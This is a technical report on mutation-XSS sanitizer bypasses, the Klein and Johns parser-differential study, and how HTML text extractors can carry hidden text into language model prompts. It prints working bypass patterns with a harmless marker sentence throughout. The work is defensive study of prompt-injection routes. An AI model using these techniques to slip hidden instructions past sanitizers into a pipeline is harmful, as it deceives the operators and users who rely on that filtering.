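Gareth Heyes, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, soon found a way around the new protection. According to PortSwigger's *Bypassing DOMPurify again with mutation XSS*, the patch searched text in the tree for signs that it might mutate, but did not account for comments. Heyes's input, again with a harmless ending, was:

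```html
<math><mtext><table><mglyph><style><!--</style><img title="--&gt;&lt;p&gt;The kettle is green.">
```

HTML does not allow `mglyph` directly inside a table, so the parser moves it in front of the table by foster parenting, the same repair that moves stray text out of tables. The element lands directly inside `mtext` but stays in the HTML namespace, a combination that the parser would not produce from a plain `<mtext><mglyph>`. The `style` element contains only the four characters `<!--`, and the marker sentence is in the image's `title` attribute. The tree serializes to:

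```html
<math><mtext><mglyph><style><!--</style><img title="--><p>The kettle is green."></mglyph><table></table></mtext></math>
```

The serializer wrote `mglyph` in its new position before the table, so on the second parse it comes straight after `mtext` and the parser puts it in the MathML namespace. The parser now treats `style` as an ordinary element and reads its contents as markup, so `<!--` starts a real comment. The comment covers the `</style>` tag and the start of the image tag, and ends at the `-->` that was inside the attribute on the first parse. The `<p>` tag then opens an ordinary paragraph containing the sentence.

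DOMPurify's developers fixed this in version 2.1. Santos then adapted Bentkowski's nested forms into a bypass that worked on versions before 2.2.2, described in *From SVG and back, yet another mutation XSS via namespace confusion*. In December 2020, Bentkowski's *Helping secure DOMPurify* described a change to the library meant to stop the whole class of attacks. Developers had spent the previous year mostly blocking them one by one.

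### Desanitization

Sonar, a company that makes tools for finding flaws in code, uses the term desanitization for the mistake OWASP warns about, in which an application edits a sanitizer's output and undoes its work. One of its examples is an application that renames `svg` elements to `custom-svg` after sanitizing. The two lines below show a string before and after such a change:

```html
<svg><style><a title="</style>The kettle is green."></a></style></svg>
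<custom-svg><style><a title="</style>The kettle is green."></a></style></custom-svg>
```

In the first line, `style` is in the SVG namespace, so it can contain a link, and the sentence is in that link's `title` attribute. In the second line, the parser has no special rules for `custom-svg` and treats it as an unknown HTML element. The contents of `style` are now raw text that ends at the first `</style>`, which leaves the sentence as visible text. The sanitizer parsed the string it returned correctly, but the application changed that string before passing it on.

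Sonar's researchers found desanitization flaws in the email services Proton Mail and Skiff, the support software osTicket and the desktop version of the email service Tutanota. In Tutanota, an attacker could run code on the recipient's computer. Developers may consider such edits cosmetic, and a language model pipeline has many points where they could be made. For example, deleting the `<svg>` and `</svg>` tags to shorten a page before extraction would have the same effect as renaming them.

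An application can change the meaning of sanitized markup without editing it, by inserting it in a new context. If the application puts the markup inside an `svg` element, the parser applies SVG's rules, although the sanitizer checked the markup under HTML's. Sonar lists this as a separate problem because a sanitizer that runs as a third-party library has no information about where its output will go.

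### Escaping angle brackets in attributes

Several of these attacks hid a closing tag inside an attribute. HTML serializers escaped quotation marks and ampersands in attributes but left `<` and `>` unchanged. On May 20, 2025, the standard changed so that serializers also escape both angle brackets. According to Bentkowski (2025) in *HTML spec change*, Chrome 138 and Firefox 140 were the first versions with the change, and Apple had included it in a test version of Safari 26.

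Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) limits the aim to preventing a browser from interpreting an attribute's value as a start tag after serializing and reparsing it. Chrome's developers tried the change on 10% of stable-version users. The only problem they heard about was an automated test that compared a page's HTML with a fixed string.

The 2019 Securitum bypass shows how the change helps. With the marker sentence, the vulnerable part of the serialized string looked like the first line below. A current browser writes the second:

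```html
<style><a id="</style>The kettle is green."></a></style>
<style><a id="&lt;/style&gt;The kettle is green."></a></style>
```

The `style` element still changes namespace on the second parse, and its contents are then parsed as raw text. Parsers do not decode character references in raw text, so `&lt;/style&gt;` cannot close the element. The sentence stays inside `style`, where an extractor would discard it.

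The change has no effect on text that is already in a raw-text element, which the serializer still writes without escaping. Escaping it would damage real stylesheets, since CSS uses `>` in its selectors and the parser would not decode the reference. Bentkowski's 2020 attack kept its `</math>` in exactly such a place. The serializer doesn't escape comments either. The table applies the new rule to the examples as if the sanitizers had no other patches:

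| Example | Hiding place after the first parse | Would the new escaping stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kinugawa's `noscript` input | `title` attribute | Yes |
| Securitum's 2019 bypass | `id` attribute | Yes |
| Bentkowski's nested forms | Text in `style` | No |
| Heyes's bypass of the patch | `title` attribute | Yes |
| Santos's bypass | `id` attribute | Yes |
| The renamed `svg` element | `title` attribute | Yes, if no later step decodes the attribute |
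| A comment inside `noscript` that contains `</noscript>` | Comment | No |

The change applies only to serialization, so the form pointer and the namespace rules stay the same. Mozilla developer tschuster was similarly cautious, proposing a release note in *Ship escaping of "&lt;" and "&gt;" in attributes* that said the change would make "certain mXSS attacks" more difficult.

The change also depends on which program serializes the markup. A current browser escapes the brackets, but a sanitizer on a server may use an older serializer or one that follows different rules. Strings saved before the change keep their unescaped brackets.

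### DOMPurify advisories in 2026

A DOMPurify flaw disclosed in 2026 illustrates the server problem. DOMPurify already checked attributes for the closing tags of some raw-text elements, but according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0540* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the check omitted five: `noscript`, `xmp`, `noembed`, `noframes` and `iframe`. An attacker could exploit the omission if an application placed the sanitized string inside one of them:

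```html
<iframe><p title="</iframe>The kettle is green.">Tea</p></iframe>
```

The sanitizer approved a paragraph with a `title` attribute, and the application then wrapped it in `iframe` tags. The next parser treats the start of the paragraph as raw text, ends the `iframe` at the closing tag inside the attribute, and leaves the marker sentence as ordinary text.

OSV's *DOMPurify is vulnerable to mutation-XSS via Re-Contextualization* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, describes a demonstration of the same kind of attack. A server ran DOMPurify with jsdom, a JavaScript program that provides the DOM outside a browser, and sent the sanitized string to a web page. The closing tag in that string was still unescaped. The visitor's browser might well have had the 2025 change, but it only parsed the string, so it never applied the new escaping. Systems that prepare web pages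 for language models often run on servers too, so their developers would need to test their own serializer.

The two entries probably concern the same gap. Their lists of elements overlap almost completely, and the affected versions also match for the current series. Fluid Attacks, whose researchers reported the second entry, lists 3.1.3 to 3.3.1 in *DOMPurify mXSS via Re-Contextualization*, and INCIBE lists the same range plus some older 2.5 releases. Version 3.3.2 contains the fix. OSV places the root cause in the application, which changed the context after sanitizing, so updating DOMPurify protects against known wrappers but does not make the practice safe in general.

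In Searchlight Cyber's *Two Bypasses for Chrome's Sanitizer API* (May 2026), Adam Kues judged that hardening in browsers and DOMPurify had left the library "safe for now", but saw "no theoretical obstacle to another bypass". The standard way of using DOMPurify still involves a round trip. Developers can avoid this by setting `RETURN_DOM`, which makes DOMPurify return the tree instead of a string. Bentkowski recommended this option in 2020, but Kues says few developers use it. The Sanitizer API now built into some browsers also avoids the round trip.

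Returning a tree does not protect against other mistakes. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41239* describes a DOMPurify setting that removes template expressions, which some web frameworks execute as code. The setting worked when the library returned a string but failed with `RETURN_DOM`. `RETURN_DOM` is also practical only if the next program can use the same tree. A Python extractor cannot directly take a tree from a JavaScript sanitizer, so a pipeline that combines them normally has to serialize the page and parse it again.

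## How often sanitizers and browsers disagree

A sanitizer on a web server checks a message with one parser, and each visitor's browser then parses the result with another. In *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024), David Klein and Martin Johns measured how often the two parsers disagree and how often a script gets through as a result. They gave 12 million fragments of hard-to-parse HTML to 11 sanitizers and bypassed nine of them.

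### Generating awkward HTML

Klein and Johns began by searching the HTML standard for elements with complicated parsing rules, and chose 47. The list includes `form` and `svg`, which earlier bypasses had relied on, and `select`, which accepts only certain elements inside it. The standard contradicts itself about `iframe`, which must be empty under the rules for authors but can contain text under the rules for parsers. They also noted errors that parsers have to repair, such as badly closed comments.

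They then wrote MutaGen, a program that starts with a short piece of HTML that runs a script and makes up to 25 random changes to it. It may add a tag, encode the text, or put everything so far inside an attribute. With the marker sentence in place of the script, three changes are enough to recreate the `noscript` trick that Kinugawa used against Google Search:

```html
The kettle is green.
</noscript>The kettle is green.
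<div id="</noscript>The kettle is green.">
<noscript><div id="</noscript>The kettle is green.">
```

According to Klein's slides for *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, this pattern bypassed four of the sanitizers.

Most of the sanitizers processed every fragment twice, once with default settings and once with relaxed settings that allowed every element and attribute MutaGen uses. The Ruby library loofah and two JavaScript sanitizers based on Google's abandoned Caja project ran only with their defaults because they don't allow such changes. If the output still contained the call to the script, the researchers loaded it in Chromium, Firefox and WebKit. Each browser parsed it once as a whole document and once as a fragment, as `innerHTML` does, because the parsing rules differ. The researchers also recorded the tree each sanitizer had built. The full run took 14.5 days.

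### Scripts that got through

Without a sanitizer, 855,290 of the fragments ran their script in at least one browser and parsing mode. Six of the 11 sanitizers let some scripts through with default settings, and three more did so with relaxed settings. Only loofah and sanitize-html, a JavaScript library, stopped them all.

The relaxed settings were more permissive than a real website would need, because testing every combination of allowed elements would have taken too long. But the bypasses usually required only one or two of the extra elements, and many sites probably adjust the defaults. AntiSamy, a Java sanitizer, comes with a configuration modelled on eBay's that even allows `noscript`.

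Another 19,843 fragments ran a script only after a sanitizer had processed them, so a website with no sanitizer would have been safe from them.

These figures don't show how often ordinary pages cause problems, since MutaGen deliberately produces difficult HTML and many fragments exploit the same flaw. Klein and Johns grouped the fragments by cause and listed 16 separate bypasses in seven sanitizers, leaving out the two based on Caja. They also counted only scripts, so they recorded no bypass if a parsing difference merely moved a sentence out of a comment and onto the page.

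### How similar the trees were

To compare a sanitizer's tree with a browser's, the researchers listed the path from the top of each tree to every leaf, meaning every item with nothing inside it. If A and B are the two sets of paths, then

```
similarity = shared paths / all distinct paths
           = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|)
```

The subtraction avoids counting the shared paths twice. Take this fragment:

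```html
<iframe><b>Tea</b></iframe>Cake
```

A browser treats the contents of `iframe` as text, bold tags included. Suppose that a sanitizer parses them as markup instead:

```
Browser:     /iframe[0]/text[0]         /text[0]
Sanitizer:   /iframe[0]/b[0]/text[0]    /text[0]
```

The trees share only the path to "Cake" out of three distinct paths, so their similarity is 1 / (2 + 2 − 1), or about 0.33. Trees with the same paths score 1, and trees with no path in common score 0.

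The table gives each sanitizer's similarity to Chromium when parsing whole documents, and the number of fragments that ran a script after sanitizing. DOMPurify appears twice because the researchers tested it with two versions of jsdom, which provides the parser when DOMPurify runs on a server.

| Sanitizer and version | Language | Similarity | Scripts run, default | Scripts run, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
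| Sanitize 6.0.0 | Ruby | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer 8.0.601 | .NET | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
| DOMPurify 2.3.10, jsdom 19 | JavaScript | 0.88 | 31 | 154 |
| DOMPurify 3.0.3, jsdom 22 | JavaScript | 0.87 | 0 | 341 |
| AntiSamy 1.7.3 | Java | 0.58 | 7 | 2,116 |
| TYPO3 html-sanitizer 2.0.15 | PHP | 0.52 | 4,754 | 52,214 |
| jsoup 1.16.1 | Java | 0.51 | 0 | 13,265 |
| google-caja-sanitizer 1.0.4 | JavaScript | 0.50 | 5,354 | Not tested |
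| sanitize-html 2.7.0 | JavaScript | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| sanitizer 0.1.3 | JavaScript | 0.36 | 4,971 | Not tested |
| loofah 2.21.3 | Ruby | 0.22 | 0 | Not tested |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer 1.6.0.1 | .NET | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

The scores range from 0.15 to 0.94 but are a poor guide to security. Loofah scored between 0.22 and 0.25, depending on the browser, and no script got past it. Sanitize had the most accurate parser but let through 2,178 fragments with relaxed settings.

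A harmless difference can lower the score a great deal. If one parser wraps everything in an extra `div`, the path to every leaf changes and the score falls to 0, although the text is the same. The researchers corrected for obvious cases, such as sanitizers that add `head` and `body` elements. The paths also leave out the wording of text and attributes, so two trees with different words can still score 1. An attacker needs only one useful difference, even if the trees are similar overall.

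### Five parsing faults

Klein and Johns traced most of the bypasses to five parsing faults. The most widespread was treating the contents of raw-text elements as markup. Every sanitizer's parser did this for at least some of these elements, so it could parse a real closing tag as part of an attribute, as DOMPurify did in the `iframe` flaw of 2026. Developers who parse HTML with an XML parser are likely to have this problem, because XML has no raw-text elements.

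The `noscript` element caused four of the 16 bypasses. A sanitizer that protects browsers should assume that the scripting flag is on, but only the two based on Caja did. Some HTML parsers made the developer choose a setting, while others, such as Nokogiri for Ruby, offered no choice. The researchers thought that leaving the flag off made sense for web scraping tools.

No sanitizer correctly implemented the rules for SVG and MathML, which the standard calls foreign content. As in Securitum's bypass, a `<p>` tag normally closes a drawing, but SVG allows HTML in certain places, such as inside its `desc` element:

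```html
<svg><desc><p>Tea</p></desc><p>Cake</p>
```

A browser puts "Tea" inside the drawing and "Cake" after it. A parser without these rules puts both inside, so a sanitizer that uses it and deletes drawings would delete "Cake" as well. Sanitize had this problem because by default it removed everything it parsed as SVG or MathML, which often included ordinary HTML.

The remaining two faults concern where a hidden stretch of text ends:

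```html
<![CDATA[<b>The kettle is green.]]>
<!-- Tea --!>The kettle is green.-->
```

The first line uses a CDATA section, which in XML marks text that the parser should take literally. In ordinary HTML, a browser treats it as a comment that ends at the first `>`, here the end of `<b>`, so the marker sentence appears on the page. A parser that ends the section only at `]]>` treats the sentence as part of the section. Klein's slides for *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* describe the same fault in HotCRP, software that many academic conferences use to review papers. An injected script there could have stolen a visitor's password.

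In the second line, the comment closes with `--!>` instead of `-->`. This is an error, but browsers accept it and display the sentence that follows. A parser that recognizes only `-->` treats that sentence as part of the comment. This fault caused three of the 16 bypasses, in TYPO3's sanitizer, AntiSamy and HtmlRuleSanitizer.

Sonar's *Sanitize client side* reports a similar set of bypasses, all caused by the parsing algorithm, that worked on most of the sanitizers written in PHP. One of them began with `<!-->`, the same empty comment as in the two-line page.

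### Serialization faults and the case for encoding

All nine of the sanitizers that Klein and Johns bypassed also made mistakes when they turned the tree back into a string. Some decoded character references and did not encode the characters again. DOMPurify did this when it ran with jsdom 19, as in this example with the marker sentence in place of a script:

```html
<svg><style>&lt;p&gt;The kettle is green.&lt;/p&gt;<keygen>
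<svg><style><p>The kettle is green.</p>
```

The first line is the input. A browser would decode its character references but treat the result as text, so it would not create a paragraph. The second line is the sanitizer's output, in which `<p>` is a real tag that closes the drawing and opens a paragraph. In attacks of this kind, the sanitizer makes a harmless fragment dangerous.

The other serialization fault was failing to encode text that the parser had classified as harmless. The sanitizers based on Caja parsed a script inside an `iframe` as text and returned it unchanged. But if the `iframe` was inside a `select` element, Chromium discarded the `iframe` tag and parsed the contents as markup.

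The researchers propose encoding every piece of text and every attribute value during serialization. The browser may still put the text in a different place than the sanitizer did, but it will find no tags in it. They calculate that this would have prevented 14 of the 16 bypasses, all except the jsdom flaw and a logic error in AntiSamy. Their proposal mentions only text and attributes, but a sanitizer would presumably also have to encode or delete comments to stop the three bypasses that used an exclamation mark.

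Encoding is also the main reason a sanitizer with an inaccurate parser can be safe. Loofah and sanitize-html misparsed raw-text elements, `noscript` and foreign content, but neither had a serialization fault. When they parsed markup as text, they encoded it on output, so the browser displayed it as characters.

About 4.5 million of loofah's 12 million outputs still contained the call to the script, and the test discarded the rest. None of those calls ran, but an instruction in the same position would reach a language model, as it would from the encoded café page.

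### Accuracy and security

An accurate sanitizer removes what its rules forbid and leaves the rest of the page intact. Klein and Johns conclude that a sanitizer on a server cannot be both accurate and secure. To be accurate, it would have to parse its input exactly as the visitor's browser will, but it has no information about which browser that is, whether the scripting flag is on, or where in the page the output will go.

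The browsers also disagreed with each other. In fragment mode, Chromium and WebKit each ran scripts from about 669,000 fragments, but Firefox ran them from only 497,941. Firefox's fragment parser stayed in SVG or MathML after tags that should have closed the drawing or formula. One bypass of HtmlSanitizer worked only because of this difference. A workaround in the sanitizer would damage some harmless content for everyone else, but Firefox users would stay at risk without it.

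The two sanitizers that were not bypassed fit this conclusion, because both gave up accuracy. Sanitize-html, for example, deletes the contents of a `textarea` element, even harmless text, whereas DOMPurify encodes the contents and keeps them. Neither approach was clearly safer overall, since some of the sanitizers that removed the most content also let through the most scripts.

The conclusion rests more on the argument about missing information than on the test results, which cover only 11 products. In a summary printed with the paper, the conference's reviewers express concern that the researchers did not adequately explain how they chose the sanitizers, so the results may not represent sanitizers in actual use. The test also left out attacks that use stylesheets.

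Passing the test does not prove that a sanitizer is secure, either. *Opinions are like bugs* (tehryanx, 2023) describes an attack on loofah that used an abruptly closed comment. Loofah relies on libxml2, a parsing library that does not interpret such comments as the current standard requires. Its comment code dates from 2000, when the standard gave no clear guidance on them.

The argument about missing information is weaker for a language model pipeline. A website's developer cannot choose visitors' browsers, but a pipeline's developer chooses the extractor and can find out in advance which parser and settings it uses.

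### Fixes and new flaws

Developers have since fixed most of the reported bypasses, often by restricting the element involved instead of correcting the parser. In *Always remove `<noscript>` elements*, Grove (2023) changed Sanitize to delete `noscript` even if a site's settings allow it. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-23627*, the flaw affected only sites that allowed the element, and version 6.0.1 fixes it. Sanitize's developers also began escaping all text after Klein and Johns reported problems with foreign content.

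TYPO3 (2023) attributed its `noscript` flaw to the serializer, which did not encode the element's contents correctly. Versions 1.5.1 and 2.1.2 fix it, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-38500* (2023). AntiSamy's developers had acknowledged the comment flaw but not yet fixed it when the study came out. That flaw affected only sites that had chosen to keep comments, and 1.7.5 is the first safe version, according to *CVE-2024-23635* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

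Some fixes were slow to reach users. Version 20 of jsdom corrected the decoding flaw, but developers install jsdom separately, so updating DOMPurify does not update its parser. Klein and Johns found projects from Mozilla and Grafana Labs that still used the vulnerable combination, and both organizations have since fixed this. The two sanitizers based on Caja have no maintainers, although an Adobe project stopped using one after the researchers' report.

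New flaws have also appeared in jsoup, a Java library that parses and sanitizes HTML. The study tested version 1.16.1. The next version, 1.16.2, added support for the SVG and MathML namespaces, according to jsoup's *Releases*. In *4 jsoup vulnerabilities*, Rogers reports a later bypass through MathML. Jsoup treated the contents of a `style` element inside MathML as text and copied them without encoding, but the browser parsed them as markup. Jsoup's developers had already banned `noscript` from its allowlists because of similar attacks, but they had no such rule for raw-text elements inside MathML and SVG.

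According to its release notes, jsoup 1.23.1 parses `noscript`, CDATA, SVG and MathML more closely to the standard than earlier versions did. It also fixes a flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-71497*, that could make jsoup parse a tag as a different element if the tag's name ended in a control character. Only sites that allowed certain raw-text elements were at risk. The flaw dates back to version 1.14.3, so it was present in the version that Klein and Johns tested. MutaGen could not have found it because it has no step that adds a control character to a tag's name.

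## How text extractors read broken HTML

An attack on a browser succeeds only if the browser parses part of the sanitized string as code. Attacking a language model requires much less, because the extractor only has to pass a sentence to the model, whether that sentence came from a paragraph, an attribute or a broken tag.

For this reason, escaping protects browsers but does little for models, as with the encoded café page. An encoded hidden paragraph looks like this:

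```html
&lt;p hidden&gt;The kettle is green.&lt;/p&gt;
```

Only the tags have changed, because none of the characters in the marker sentence has a special meaning in HTML. The extractor may then undo that change. Python's built-in HTML parser converts character references to ordinary characters by default, according to the Python documentation's *html.parser*, so the model would receive `<p hidden>The kettle is green.</p>` as plain text.

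A website can also send a Content Security Policy, a list of rules about which scripts the browser may run, and the browser may block an injected script that the sanitizer missed. No such policy can stop a language model from reading text already in its prompt.

A browser displays a page's footer and menus, but an extractor may discard them. If an attacker plants a sentence there, whether it reaches the model depends on the extractor.

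### Types of extractor

The simplest extractors are tag strippers, which delete markup without building a tree. Some use a search pattern such as `<[^>]*>`, which matches everything from a `<` to the next `>`. The pattern fails if there is a `>` inside a tag or a comment:

```html
<p title="> The kettle is green.">Tea</p>
<!-- > The kettle is green. -->
```

An HTML parser puts the marker sentence in an attribute in the first line and in a comment in the second. The tag stripper's pattern stops at the first `>` in each line, so the stripper outputs the sentence in both cases. If the sanitizer's serializer follows the 2025 change to the HTML standard, it writes the `>` in the attribute as `&gt;`, and the pattern then matches the whole tag. The change doesn't apply to comments, so the second line would still expose the sentence.

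Other tag strippers use a parser that goes through the page and reports each tag and each stretch of text in turn. Python's parser works this way, and a basic extractor takes only a few lines:

```python
from html.parser import HTMLParser

class Stripper(HTMLParser):
    def handle_data(self, data):
        print(data, end="")
```

Python calls `handle_data` for ordinary text, but also for the contents of `script` and `style`. From the café page, this program would print `Café open dailycount()Tea & cake`. The developer has to add a rule that skips scripts, and such rules are fragile without a tree. The Python documentation notes that the parser doesn't check whether end tags match start tags, and doesn't report the end of an element that closes implicitly. Suppose the developer wants to skip hidden paragraphs, so the program stops printing at `<p hidden>` and starts again at the next `</p>`:

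```html
<p hidden>The kettle is green.<p>Cake
```

In HTML, the second `<p>` closes the hidden paragraph, so a browser displays "Cake". The program never receives a `</p>` and prints nothing.

Extractors that build a full tree avoid this problem because the parser closes the hidden paragraph before the extractor selects what to keep. But they are only as accurate as their parser. Beautiful Soup, a popular Python library for extracting data from web pages, lets developers choose between several parsers, so two programs that use it may build different trees from the same page.

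Main-content extractors also try to separate a page's main text from boilerplate (menus, advertisements and other repeated material). *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three that developers have used to build large training datasets. JusText divides the page into blocks and classifies each by features such as its length, how much of it is links, and how often it contains stopwords (common words like "the" and "is"). Resiliparse applies simple rules about tags and text patterns and is designed for speed. Trafilatura tries to keep lists, tables and readers' comments as well as full sentences, and can fall back on other extractors, including jusText.

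These rules are public, so an attacker can write text that satisfies them. Under jusText's criteria, a marker sentence inside a long English paragraph without links would look like main content, but the same sentence alone in a table cell probably would not.

HTML-to-Markdown converters go through the tree and write the Markdown equivalent of each element. They may keep text that a plain-text extractor drops, such as an image's `title` attribute, because Markdown has syntax for it.

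Two of the systems in Foley's comparison are small language models. The 0.6-billion-parameter MinerU-HTML labels each element as main content or not, so another program presumably has to parse the page into elements first. ReaderLM-v2 writes the Markdown itself and has no explicit parsing rules that a developer could compare with the sanitizer's. Its input includes any comments and attributes left in the HTML, so it could in principle copy them or follow instructions in them. In Foley's tests, both models were much slower than Resiliparse, which took 0.03 seconds per page on an ordinary computer. On a data-centre graphics processor, MinerU-HTML took 1.6 seconds per page and ReaderLM-v2 took 10.4 seconds.

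### textContent and innerText

An extractor that runs inside a browser can get an element's text from either of two properties. `textContent` joins all the text inside the element and ignores styling. `innerText` takes styling into account if the browser has rendered the element, and leaves out text that the page's styles remove from display. Neither includes comments. Take this fragment:

```html
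<div>Tea<p hidden>The kettle is green.</p><style>p {color: green}</style></div>
```

The two properties of the `div` element would be:

```
textContent:   TeaThe kettle is green.p {color: green}
innerText:     Tea
```

`innerText` is closer to what a person sees. It omits text styled with `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`, but still includes text that nobody can read, such as white text on a white background or text positioned off the edge of the screen.

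The output of `innerText` also depends on whether the browser has rendered the element. If a script parses a string but never adds the result to the page, `innerText` returns the same text as `textContent`. An extractor that omits hidden paragraphs when tested on live pages could therefore start including them if a developer later skips adding the parsed HTML to the page to save time.

Extractors that run outside a browser usually don't apply stylesheets. They work more like `textContent`, with added rules such as skipping `style` elements or anything with a `hidden` attribute.

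A sanitizer can accidentally defeat those added rules. Suppose its allowlist includes `p` elements but not the `hidden` attribute. It turns `<p hidden>The kettle is green.</p>` into `<p>The kettle is green.</p>`, and an extractor that would have skipped the hidden paragraph now outputs it. The sanitizer deleted the attribute that the extractor's rule relied on, but both programs parsed the paragraph correctly, so this isn't a parser differential.

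### How much extractors disagree

Li and colleagues ran three extractors, Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, on the same pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then applied the same quality filters to each set of texts and removed duplicates. Of the pages that survived, 61% did so with only one extractor. On 26.7% of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages.

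These percentages probably exaggerate how much the texts themselves differ. A small change in a page's text could push the page below the filter's threshold. If two pages are near copies, deduplication might keep one from Resiliparse's output and the other from Trafilatura's. When Li and colleagues combined the three sets and removed duplicates again, the collection shrank by 7–8%.

The extractors differed more clearly on tables and code. JusText generally removed tables altogether. Resiliparse separated cells with spaces but sometimes merged columns, and Trafilatura produced Markdown tables but sometimes lost cell contents. JusText also often left out code blocks, while Trafilatura kept some but removed their line breaks and indentation. A marker sentence in a table cell might therefore reach a model through Resiliparse but not through jusText.

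A language model trained on Resiliparse's version of pages that contained tables scored 11.9% on a test of questions about tables. Models trained on the Trafilatura and jusText versions of those pages scored 3.7% and 1.6%.

Most of these differences don't show up in general benchmarks. In *Blu-WERP*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) also trained a model on the output of each of the three extractors. The models' average scores across several benchmarks were between 44.0% and 44.7%. A developer comparing extractors by such scores might reasonably conclude that they were interchangeable.

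Foley compared each extractor's output with a reference text for each page, which a language model drafted and a person reviewed. The F1 score in the table combines precision, the share of extracted words that belong in the main text, with recall, the share of the main text's words that the extractor found:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Foley also chose short phrases that a correct extraction must contain, and others from the boilerplate that it must leave out. The table covers the six extractors with published results for both tests, on a set of 1,497 pages:

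| Extractor | Average F1 | Required phrases found | Boilerplate phrases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| rs-trafilatura | 0.859 | 75.6% | 9.6% |
| Resiliparse | 0.797 | 74.5% | 22.8% |
| Trafilatura | 0.791 | 69.5% | 6.6% |
| dom-smoothie | 0.762 | 65.6% | 6.9% |
| Readability | 0.674 | 67.4% | 7.5% |
| Goose3 | 0.651 | 49.5% | 2.4% |

Foley developed rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these pages, but it also came first on a separate set he had not used during development.

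The last column is a rough guide to how often an extractor might keep an instruction placed in a footer or sidebar. Resiliparse included nearly ten times as many boilerplate phrases as Goose3. But Goose3 included so few because it discarded a lot of text overall, including half of the phrases it should have kept. Removing boilerplate also wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the main article.

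Six leading extractors scored similarly on articles, with F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.93, but their scores on forums ranged from 0.52 to 0.79. Some extractors treat any element labelled as a comment as boilerplate, even on forums, where comments are the main content.

On product pages, much of the text may be in JSON-LD, structured data that shops put in a `script` element for search engines. Foley suggests that extractors fall back on this data when the visible page contains too little text. An extractor that does so outputs text from a `script` element, which most sanitizer developers would assume never reaches a reader.

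Neither comparison used deliberately malformed pages or measured the effect of a sanitizer. Foley's F1 score also ignores word order, so an extractor would lose no points if its parser moved text out of a table to the wrong place. The results therefore show that a test with one extractor is weak evidence about another, but not how often a sanitizer and an extractor disagree in a way an attacker could exploit.

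### A hidden paragraph inside noscript

The `noscript` element shows how a person, a sanitizer and an extractor can get different text from a single valid line of HTML:

```html
<p>Café open daily</p><noscript><p hidden>The kettle is green.</p></noscript>
```

Suppose the sanitizer parses HTML with the scripting flag on and the extractor parses it with the flag off. The sanitizer allows paragraphs and `noscript` but deletes any element with a `hidden` attribute. The extractor collects the text of every paragraph, including hidden ones. The results below are derived from the HTML standard, not from tests of particular programs.

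A visitor with scripts turned on sees only "Café open daily" because `noscript` represents nothing when scripting is enabled, according to W3C's *The noscript element*. A visitor with scripts turned off gets the element's contents, but the `hidden` attribute still keeps the paragraph off the screen.

The sanitizer treats everything inside `noscript` as a string of characters:

```
body
├─ p
│  └─ "Café open daily"
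└─ noscript
   └─ "<p hidden>The kettle is green.</p>"
```

This tree contains no hidden paragraph, so the sanitizer has nothing to delete. According to WHATWG, a serializer writes the text in `noscript` without escaping it when scripting is enabled, so the sanitizer returns the line unchanged.

The extractor then parses the same string as markup:

```
body
├─ p
│  └─ "Café open daily"
└─ noscript
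   └─ p (hidden)
      └─ "The kettle is green."
```

It collects both paragraphs:

| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Person, scripts on or off | Café open daily |
| Paragraphs in the sanitizer's tree | Café open daily |
| Paragraphs in the extractor's tree | Café open daily The kettle is green. |

This is a parser differential because the same extraction rule gives safe text from the sanitizer's tree and unsafe text from the extractor's. An extractor that worked like `textContent` would output the marker sentence from either tree, though with literal tags around it from the sanitizer's. By the earlier definition, that would be permitted hidden text. Turning off the sanitizer's scripting flag would fix both cases, since the sanitizer would then find and delete the hidden paragraph.

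Escaping the contents of `noscript` would not solve the problem, because an extractor with the scripting flag off would decode the character references and the sentence would become ordinary text inside the element. An extractor that collects all text would then include it, although one that collects only paragraphs would not.

Developers may not know which setting their extractor uses. Python's parser has the scripting flag off by default. Python added the flag in version 3.14.1 and, according to the documentation for the older 3.9 series, also in version 3.9.25.

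The current HTML standard has replaced the scripting flag with four modes. A parser treats the contents of `noscript` as markup only in Disabled mode. Browsers haven't always agreed on when to use that mode. On WHATWG's issue tracker for the standard, one participant noted that Chrome's and Safari's engines turned scripting off when they parsed the contents of a `template` element, but Firefox's left it on. They suggested parsing every page as if scripting were enabled, which would remove the difference but might make pages worse for people who turn scripts off.

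An extractor may also apply its own policy after parsing. One developer proposed on GitHub that an HTML-to-text converter skip `noscript`, because its contents are "not really considered part of the raw text" of a document. In HtmlUnit, a headless browser written in Java, `noscript` is visible by default when JavaScript is off. When JavaScript is on, the element is usually hidden, but one compatibility feature makes it visible again. A pipeline that uses HtmlUnit could therefore extract different text from the same page after somebody turns off JavaScript to make it load faster.

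### Raw-text elements and unclosed comments

Python's parser used to recognize fewer raw-text elements than a browser does. *Support more RAWTEXT and PLAINTEXT elements in HTMLParser* (Storchaka) added `xmp`, `iframe`, `noembed`, `noframes` and the obsolete `plaintext` element, which turns the rest of the page into text. Earlier versions parsed the contents of all five as markup. Python's maintainers also added the change to older release series, so a routine Python update can change an extractor's output even if the extractor's own code is unchanged.

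The next table compares a parser that follows the HTML standard with other parsers. As with `noscript`, the results are derived, in this case from the standard, the description of Storchaka's change and Sonar's account of PHP. They assume that the program discards comments and the contents of `style`, `iframe` and `textarea`, and keeps all other text.

| Markup | Text under the HTML standard | Text under another parser |
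|---|---|---|
| `Tea <!-- The kettle is green.` | Tea | Pattern-based tag stripper: the whole line |
| `Tea <42 The kettle is green.>` | The whole line | Pattern-based tag stripper: Tea |
| `<iframe><!--</iframe>The kettle is green.-->` | The kettle is green.--> | Python before the change: nothing |
| `<plaintext><!--The kettle is green.-->` | `<!--The kettle is green.-->` | Python before the change: nothing |
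| `<textarea><!--</textarea>The kettle is green.-->` | The kettle is green.--> | PHP's older parser: nothing |
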